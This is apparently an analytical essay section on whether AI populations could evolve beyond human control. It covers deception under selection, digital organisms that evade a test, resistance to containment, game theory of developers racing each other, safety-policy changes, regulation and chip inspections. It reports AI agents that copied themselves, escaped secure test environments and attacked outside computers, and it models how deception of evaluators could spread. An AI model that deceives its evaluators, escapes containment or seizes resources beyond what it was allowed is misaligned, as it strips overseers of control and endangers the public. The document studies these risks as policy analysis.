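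Boudry doubts that current models deceive anyone in a meaningful sense. He thinks they mostly continue the story they are given, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. He adds that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, which makes deception a disadvantage. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Their argument is stronger on safety, because a deceptive agent can cost a company money even if it is only imitating fiction.

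Harris's model shows how deception could spread while people control reproduction. In the model, AIs design their successors, and people decide how much compute each one gets. An AI's success is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving the people who evaluate it. Harris assumes that success has an upper limit and that every AI's chance of leaving an exact copy, whose descendants are also exact copies, never falls below a fixed minimum. Under these assumptions, the population approaches the highest reachable levels of both capability and deception over time. He suggests allocating compute by objective tests instead, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. AIs might still exploit flaws in such a test, but they would gain nothing by fooling a human judge.

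The model assumes that deception never reduces an AI's success, which Boudry disputes. If deception instead raised an AI's success by 10% when nobody noticed and lowered it by 40% when somebody did, it would help on average only if people caught fewer than one deception in five. Retraining works well against deception that companies can detect, but it also favours deception that they can't. Boudry cites models' improving scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working, but those scores don't measure how much the tests miss.

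Boudry and Friederich argue that deceptive intentions seem to presuppose the selfishness they are supposed to explain. But behaviour can work as deception without any intentions, as a case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, shows. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment by its inputs and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria made the inputs match those of the main environment, some programs evolved to use their faster copying methods only at random, so a share of them passed the test.

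Those programs were far too simple to intend anything, but unlike large AI models, they had gone through many generations of selection against a fixed test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each program's ancestors had copied themselves and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors in the main environment.

### Containment and resistance

If people attack a population and miss some of its members, the survivors tend to be the hardest to kill. Müller and his co-authors compare the control of AI reproduction with antibiotics, whose widespread use favours resistant bacteria. They conclude that any imperfect control will select most strongly for the ability to escape it.

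Suppose a monthly search deletes 99% of ordinary feral copies but only 50% of a rare resistant kind. Suppose also that both kinds copy themselves equally fast. Each search then multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies by 50. If the resistant kind starts at one in a million, it makes up 86% of the population after four searches.

Eradicating feral AI doesn't require perfect control. If only 10,000 copies exist, there is probably no resistant one among them, and two quick searches leave about one copy. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated, but health workers did it without vaccinating everyone. In many places they found cases and vaccinated the people around them, which was enough to keep the reproduction number below 1. Eradicating feral AI would be most likely to succeed while the population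 was small and hadn't had time to vary.

Boudry agrees that people would struggle to eliminate feral AI. He expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, in which neither side wins for good. Defenders have always responded before a virus infected every computer.

The history of computer viruses shows that defenders can live with hostile software for decades, but it is weaker evidence about software that evolves. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, so defenders have mainly been fighting human programmers. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. A researcher slowed it by registering a web address that turned out to work as an off switch. People later released versions without the switch, but the worm couldn't remove it by itself, whereas a feral AI able to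 rewrite its own code might be able to.

Boudry also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. One reason is that a parasite that kills every host has nowhere left to live. That restraint would apply to AI as long as it needs people to run power stations and chip factories. Competitors lack it because they can do without the population they replace. And a parasite that infects several host species can exterminate one of them. Researchers have linked a fungus that infects amphibians to the extinction of about 90 species.

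Boudry acknowledges that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he expects feral AI to face competition from domesticated AI. Feral and domesticated populations have competed before, including in the Americas after 1957.

### The honey bees that escaped in Brazil

Brazilian beekeepers kept European honey bees, which did poorly in the tropics. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr imported queens from Africa, hoping to breed a bee as productive as the African ones and as gentle as the European ones. He kept the colonies near Rio Claro, in the state of São Paulo, in hives fitted with grids that let worker bees through but not the larger queens. According to the usual account, a visiting beekeeper removed the grids in 1957, and 26 colonies flew off with their queens.

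Their descendants, known as Africanized bees, reached Panama in 1982, Mexico in 1986 and Hidalgo, Texas, in October 1990. Hidalgo is about 7,700 kilometres from Rio Claro in a straight line, so the bees averaged more than 230 kilometres a year. The entomologist Gard Otis estimated that in French Guiana one colony could become about 16 within a year. At that rate, 26 colonies would become more than a million in under four years. From 1987 the Mexican and American governments trapped and destroyed swarms in southern Mexico but didn't stop the advance.

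Kerr's team controlled the bees' reproduction until one person's mistake ended that control, without the bees first gradually evolving towards independence. The case also counts against relying on domesticated populations to contain feral ones. Queens mate in flight, so European queens in the tropics mated with Africanized males, and European colonies declined. Nelson, Wallberg and Webster (2017) found that Africanized bees in Brazil still had about 84% African ancestry after decades of interbreeding.

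But Kerr's bees were hardly domesticated when they escaped. They came from African populations that lived mostly in the wild, and he had kept them for about a year. They were already quick to swarm and sting. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that dogs remain friendlier than wolves even after generations of living feral, because people shaped their ancestors. AI has never been wild. The bees therefore show how fast a population spreads if it is already good at living on its own, but not whether AI trained to be helpful would be good at it. The bees also found food and nest sites that nobody guarded, whereas feral AI would need computers that belong to someone.

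The bees did not replace people either. By a common estimate, their stings have killed about 1,000 people, but Brazilian beekeepers learned to manage them and built a large honey industry. Cold winters limited the bees' spread north and south, which capped their carrying capacity even though nobody controlled their growth rate. In Puerto Rico, where they arrived in the 1990s, they became much gentler within about two decades, perhaps because people on the crowded island kept destroying the most aggressive colonies. If so, people can still shape a feral population by choosing which members to remove. But this selection would have acted on a trait people could easily notice, and bees could survive it by stinging less, without having to hide anything.

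### The July exchange and a proposal for thresholds

By the summer of 2026, both sides thought uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous and wanted to prevent AI from replicating by itself. But in a letter that PNAS published in July, Boudry argued that Müller and his co-authors had overstated how close this danger was.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They concede that these abilities didn't evolve, but say the abilities make a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. The experiments are evidence against the view that self-copying is far off, but they don't show that the copies could pay for their own compute or produce varied descendants, both of which sustained evolution would require.

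The two sides also disagreed about comparing AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The April paper had warned that a "Wuhan moment" for AI was near. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how new diseases could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have made this less likely.

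They also appeal to the precautionary principle, saying people should prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. This is advice about how to act under uncertainty and can't show how near the danger is. The version they quote, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, also covers only "cost-effective measures". It supports cheap safeguards more clearly than the absolute, centralised control of AI reproduction that they recommend. Such control would be very hard to impose on open-weight models that people have already copied.

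Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios but argue that regulators can't enforce it until somebody makes it measurable. They propose that developers check whether an AI system, including its tools and memory, has five properties:

- It can start new instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
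- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Some versions do better than others, for example in tests, in the market or at avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a web browser or rented computers.

Developers of powerful agents would keep records of each system's ancestry, much as Ofria had to. They could not release systems that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke and would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

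Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows that the checklist is useful but can be hard to apply. Their agents clearly had inheritance, variation and selection, but their only tool was for submitting answers. It is harder to say whether the system started new instances by itself. Software replaced the bankrupt agents automatically, but people had written the rules and could have stopped it at any time. Many companies' agents would be similarly hard to classify.

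Most of the thresholds Rana and Singh call for are yes-or-no rules. Regulators could add a numerical one by using ancestry records to estimate s/d, the reproduction number in the permission equation. But the records and the revocable signatures depend on developers' cooperation, and someone who runs an altered open-weight model can leave both out.

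## Competition among developers and attempts to agree on a slower pace

Premise 4 is that people will use their control over AI's growth before it is too late. Competing companies have much of that control, and a company can want everyone to slow down but still have good reasons not to slow down itself.

### A game with four developers

Suppose four developers each choose a growth level, x, which could stand for the number of AI instances they add in a year. Each receives

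10x − x²/2 − 2 × (the total growth of all four)

The first two terms are the developer's earnings, which level off as it grows. The last term is the harm that AI growth by any developer does to all of them, for example by making a disaster more likely.

An extra unit of growth earns its developer 10 − x and costs it 2, so a developer that considers only its own payoff keeps growing until x is 8. The same unit also costs the other three developers a total of 6. If all four count the whole cost of 8, they stop when x is 2.

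| What the developers do | Total growth | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts alone and chooses 8 | 32 | −16 each |
| All four agree on 2 | 8 | +2 each |
| One slows to 2 and three stay at 8 | 26 | −34 for the one that slows, −4 for the others |
| Three keep to 2 and one goes back to 8 | 14 | +20 for the one that goes back, −10 for the others |

Whatever the others do, each developer does best by choosing 8, though all four would be better off if they all chose 2. A developer that left the industry by choosing zero while the others stayed at 8 would end with −48, because it would still suffer the harm but earn nothing.

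Partial agreements help somewhat. If three of the four developers choose 4, the level that is best for them as a group, total growth falls from 32 to 20. Each of the three gets −8, while the outsider gets +8. The outsider would get only +2 in an agreement of all four, so it has no reason to join.

A full agreement can last if the developers play repeatedly and all return to 8 once anyone breaks it. A developer that breaks it gains 18 in the first round (20 instead of 2) and loses 18 in every later one (−16 instead of 2). Cheating therefore brings no expected gain if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. If the others need four rounds to notice, the chance has to be at least 84%. A developer that expects to win for good within a year or two has little reason to care about later rounds.

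A government could get the same result without an agreement by charging developers 6 for each unit of growth. Each developer would then choose 2 units out of self-interest.

The game leaves out a great deal. Its developers are equally strong, and none can reduce the harm by spending more on safety. It also counts only the effects on developers. If each unit of growth does a further 2 units of harm to the rest of the public, the best level for everyone is zero, and even the agreement on 2 allows too much growth. Finally, the game has no reward for finishing first.

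### Races that somebody wins

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of competition among AI developers in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each competitor in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a competitor's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins. The chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the other competitors' levels.

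Suppose two companies know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and that losing is worth nothing to either. The leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because above that its rival could overtake it by abandoning safety altogether. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If the loser would still receive half as much as the winner, the rival has less reason to gamble, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

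More competitors make disaster more likely because the leader's margin over the runner-up shrinks. If each company's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two companies and a fifth with four. When losers get nothing, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two companies to 80% with four.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that disaster becomes more likely when competitors know one another's capabilities. A leader that doesn't know how close its rival is may take precautions it would skip if it knew the race was close. Publishing how capable each company's unreleased models are could therefore do harm, even if it helps to publish whether each company follows safety rules.

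The model assumes that one company wins permanently, which hasn't happened so far. OpenAI led the industry after it released ChatGPT in 2022. By September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. But companies may still behave as if whoever takes the lead next will keep it.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues study when governments should regulate such a race. In their model, developers need a set number of steps to reach AI supremacy. Safe developers give up some of their payoff at each step and move more slowly, while unsafe ones risk losing what they have won. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

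Suppose the prize is close and very large, and unsafe developers are 50% faster. If the risk of losing everything is below 33%, developers as a group earn more by being unsafe. If it is above 78%, they tend towards safety without regulation. Between those figures, they would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only under some conditions, and that it can suppress beneficial risk-taking when supremacy is far off.

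Those thresholds count only developers' winnings, and in the basic model an unsafe developer bears the risk itself. When the risk falls on billions of bystanders, higher earnings for unsafe developers are no argument against regulation. The useful result for premise 4 is the wide middle range, where developers can face more than a 50% chance of ruin and still not slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the intuition that a large enough danger would stop the race. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe is. Suppose a company expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway, and the resulting disaster would hit both of them equally. Waiting wouldn't prevent the disaster, so the company's choice depends only on the advantage of being first, however bad the disaster would be.

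The result assumes that the rival is certain to go ahead and that a company's own restraint makes little difference to the total risk. If waiting does reduce the risk, it can be profitable. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) values a deployed system at π/(ρ + λ), where π is yearly profit, ρ is the interest rate and λ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends the profits. With ρ and λ both at 5%, a system is worth ten years' profit. If a delay would cut λ to 3%, it would be worth 12.5 years' profit. Leaving aside the income lost while it waits, the developer gains from the delay only if it loses less than a fifth of its later profits to faster rivals, so a company that expects to lose half its market won't wait.

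### Promises to pause

The companies' published safety policies test these models, because several once included a promise to stop unilaterally. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

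Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. The company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In terms of the four-developer game, Anthropic promised to accept a payoff of −34 if necessary, then withdrew the promise.

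The new policy kept a narrower commitment. Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is easier to keep because a leader loses least by waiting. But Anthropic's management judges whether both conditions are met, and in a close race every company can believe that another is ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, puts its commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix. It also provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, which could make a bad decision more embarrassing for the company without preventing it.

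OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their promises depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to keep developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was below "critical". The April 2025 version still required OpenAI to halt development of a model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to announce any such change and to make one only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

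Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, listed pausing development or deployment as one response if a model neared a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it extended some of its safety reviews to models it uses widely in-house.

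These changes seem to weaken premise 4, since three leading developers moved towards the behaviour that the game predicts. But a lasting agreement also needs promises that depend on what others do. In the repeated game, the developers stay at 2 only because each will go back to 8 if another does. An unconditional promise to stay at 2 would leave the others free to grow. However, the clauses so far mostly cover when a company may lower its standards because a rival has, and give much less detail on when it would slow down because a rival had.

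### Delays that companies made alone

Developers have sometimes held models back to their own disadvantage. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse, and released it nine months later. Anthropic chose not to release a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and gained a large lead among consumers, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, then released it in August.

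Anthropic announced a further delay on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed pretraining of the company's next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted time to improve security and alignment. The delay did not affect models already on sale.

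Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays both figures from Reuters. As with the 8 and 2 in the game, a developer chooses one level for itself but would prefer another for everyone. Lo and Zhao estimate that an AI generation takes three months to a year, so a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 4 to 15%. A 90-day wait could almost double the shortest cycles if the developer did no other useful work on the next model in the meantime.

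Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85. This is weak evidence against the view that a public company's shareholders would revolt at any restraint, because it covers only one day and investors may have expected a short delay to cost little.

All these delays were short, and none limited the number of AI instances. If the AI population doubles every nine months, it grows about 11% in six weeks. Anthropic's delay affects when a better model arrives, but customers can still start new copies of existing models. In the competition equations, delay alone doesn't change the outcome.

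### The calls to slow down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed the statement on pacing AI that Clark reported in his newsletter. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

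Amodei (2026) made a similar request on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' computers. He thinks a more capable group with similar aims might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

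Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day.

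Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make models safe, and he expects progress still to seem fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The essay proposes laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of the frontier as a whole.

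Critics doubted that the companies should decide. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader benefits if everyone slows down and keeps their current position. That gives rivals and officials reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. In the game, the agreement on 2 benefits all four developers, so whichever one proposes it has a selfish reason to do so.

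### Whether competitors may agree

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more for less. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the leaders' public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune.

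The plaintiffs object to replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, as Huamani explains, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. Under their reading of the law, the four developers in the game could not legally agree on the choice that brings +2, but each would still be free to make the one that brings −34.

Courts have good reason to be wary of such agreements, though. Companies that wanted to raise prices would also restrict output together and claim to be doing it for the public. An agreement to slow AI differs from a cartel only if AI growth harms people who have no say in it. A judge would have to assess that harm, and the companies have most of the evidence.

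Amodei foresaw the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies could start without waiting for an exemption. He was probably right about some measures. Two companies can each invite outside evaluators without agreeing on anything. In late September, OpenAI paused its own training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, Fortune reported. Altman's answer works less well for a shared limit on growth, which is useful to each company only if the others accept it too.

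Officials were mostly unsympathetic. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep smaller competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption they sought as broad, whereas Amodei's essay asked for a narrow one.

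Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators tried to attach such an exemption to the annual defence bill. Another American official was more open than the FTC's chairman to possible safety collaborations, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about them before deciding whether they were a problem. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the European Union's chief antitrust enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies and argued that competition itself reduces the risk. Competition can reduce risk where customers notice which product is safer, but it does much less to prevent harm to people who aren't customers.

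In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the regulators. If they are right that existing law already permits narrow agreements, companies could draft one and ask the agencies to review it. No company had publicly done so by early December. A business group chose the experts, so they aren't a random sample of the profession, and none of them can tell a company how a particular judge would rule.

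### What governments could impose

A law would avoid the antitrust problem and remove the penalty for slowing down alone. The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. President Trump dismissed the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House later told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Audits might reveal that a company is growing recklessly, but they don't set a limit on growth.

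*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee during the summer but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were more ambitious and were under discussion by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

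| Proposal | Main requirement | Who tests the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, with possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside the companies |

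The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on premise 4. Under the Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also limit the compute and other inputs used to develop frontier models, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

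*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a proposal sponsored by two Democrats and one Republican. It would set minimum standards that states may exceed, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would take effect almost at once. Most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, in which time an AI population that doubles every nine months would quadruple.

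Even the strongest of these provisions would limit how models improve rather than how many copies people run. A company could obey a cap on capability growth while filling every new data centre with instances of an approved model. None of the three bills is meant to limit the compute available for running AI or to reserve resources for people. Either measure could prevent replacement in the competition equations.

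Politics was moving towards regulation, though. A poll for the newsletter Transformer, which Hashim edits, found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, although President Trump could still veto their bills. In early December, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman called for standards that would let people "remain in control of the future".

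Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine of 3% equals about 11 days' sales. A company that expected to gain a lasting lead by breaking a rule might pay it. Losing access to European customers would hurt much more. The power to cut off that access comes closer to the charge of 6 in the game, because it makes growth less profitable for the company that causes the harm. But the Commission can't order a company to shut down instances that serve customers in Texas or Singapore, and the AI Act doesn't limit the total amount of AI.

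### China and the case for mutual restraint

An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers. Amodei answers that the United States has a large enough lead to be somewhat cautious and can protect that lead by restricting chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But this policy means asking China to cooperate on slowing AI while denying it the means to catch up. China called the American campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, and a slowdown would look like one to the side that is behind.

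In September 2026, around a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline can stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, so a hotline can quickly lead to limits when both sides want them.

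Whether countries should want to agree on a slower pace depends on how each ranks the outcomes. Supporters of racing think each country does best by racing whatever the other does, as in the four-developer game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that ranking, arguing that speed also makes disasters more likely for the country that races, that the prize may be smaller than people think, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

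In the four-developer game, this disagreement is about how much a developer's growth harms that developer. Each unit of growth does its own developer 2 units of harm. If the harm were 10 or more, every developer would choose zero growth without any agreement, even if its rivals were growing. A government that believed its own AI was likely to escape its control would be in that position. One that thought only the other side's AI was dangerous would keep racing. Evidence about how often AI systems escape their developers' control could therefore change countries' behaviour more than appeals to cooperate, if both sides believed it.

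### What inspectors would have to check

In the repeated game, an agreement lasts only if the parties can detect cheating quickly. Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the way to verify companies' promises, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The method has limits even when the parties are on good terms, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's published report showed. Rival governments would be very unlikely to let each other's inspectors read research plans.

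A limit on compute is easier to check because inspectors can count chips. They would first need a register of every advanced chip, starting with those the factories ship. Owners would have to report sales, breakages and moves, and inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips were where their owners said they were.

Current record-keeping falls well short of this. In early December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. Two rival governments would need a much better system, since a seller and a senator can't agree on where one customer's chips are.

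Inspectors would also have to find undeclared data centres. Satellites can spot the largest, but 10,000 H100 processors, enough for a very large training run, need only 10 to 15 megawatts, about as much as a big factory. A government could hide several such sites. It would need many more chips to run a large population of instances, so a secret workforce of AI agents is easier to detect than a secret training run.

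A cap on the total number of chips requires no more than this, but a rule about how people use them, such as a limit on the size of training runs, requires inspectors to know what each chip has been used for. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The owner would hand over records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched those records.

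Inspectors could check a small sample of chips. If 1% of a country's declared chips took part in a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one that had. If only 0.1% took part, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. But the method works only if owners can't tamper with the chips, and replacing the millions already in use would take years.

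Even perfect hardware inspections would not detect improvements in software, which let developers run more instances, or more capable ones, on the same chips. The parties would have to lower the hardware cap regularly to keep the AI population constant, and each would have an incentive to underreport its own progress.

### Technologies that rivals did restrain

Optimists point out that competitors have accepted limits before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers around the world complied, though some could have won prizes by going ahead. They resumed most of the work under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The pause lasted less than a year and affected a small field in which almost nobody had yet invested money.

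The 1987 Montreal Protocol applied to an existing industry, phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, so staying out meant losing sales. The equivalent in the four-developer game would be a penalty large enough to make the outsider prefer +2 to +8. Large producers such as DuPont were also developing substitutes to sell instead. Every country eventually joined, and production of the banned chemicals fell by about 99%. AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell, but the countries that control the chip supply could impose a similar penalty by refusing to supply outsiders.

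Nuclear arms control is both an encouraging precedent and a warning. The 1963 treaty stopped American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, but the superpowers kept testing underground, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty also didn't limit how many weapons they could build, and their combined stockpile grew from about 32,000 warheads that year to a peak of roughly 70,000 in 1986. A 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles, 2,692 in all. Each side stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories, much as a compute agreement might station them at chip plants.

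The convention banning biological weapons, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Research on making AI more capable is more like biological weapons work than missile building, because much of it fits in ordinary buildings. Missiles are a better comparison for the size of the AI population, since using AI on a large scale needs equipment that inspectors can count.

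These cases show that rivals can act in time. They also suggest that the rivals needed help to do so, since the agreements that lasted had either inspections or penalties for outsiders. Governments negotiated over years, whereas Amodei is worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

### Whether the market rewards controllable AI

Some optimists think developers will restrain AI without an agreement, because customers don't want software that ignores instructions or attacks other companies. A bank that loses money because an AI agent ignored instructions can change suppliers the same week, and a bad enough incident can cost a developer far more than safety research would.

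Amodei adds that employees create a similar incentive. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own strategy, but the mechanism is real, because every leading developer wants to hire from the same few thousand people. Mowshowitz accepts that the mechanism works but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the field to use it, and that its progress then pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

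But customers can't reward kinds of control they can't check, such as whether an agent would copy itself elsewhere if it had the chance.

Controllable AI is also a better product, so people buy more of it. Suppose safety work halves the harm in the four-developer game, from 2 to 1 for each unit of growth. If the developers still act alone, each then ends with +13.5 instead of −16. But each also raises its growth from 8 to 9, which raises the total from 32 to 36.

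## AI systems that obtain resources without permission

Premise 5 is that people will keep control over AI's growth for as long as they need it. They would lose that control if an AI population could copy itself faster than people could remove the copies, because refusing permission would no longer stop the growth. By early December 2026, nobody had reported such a population. But that year, AI agents in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute attacked outside computers or the people who maintain those computers, so it matters what kept the agents from going further.

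### Four abilities that such growth requires

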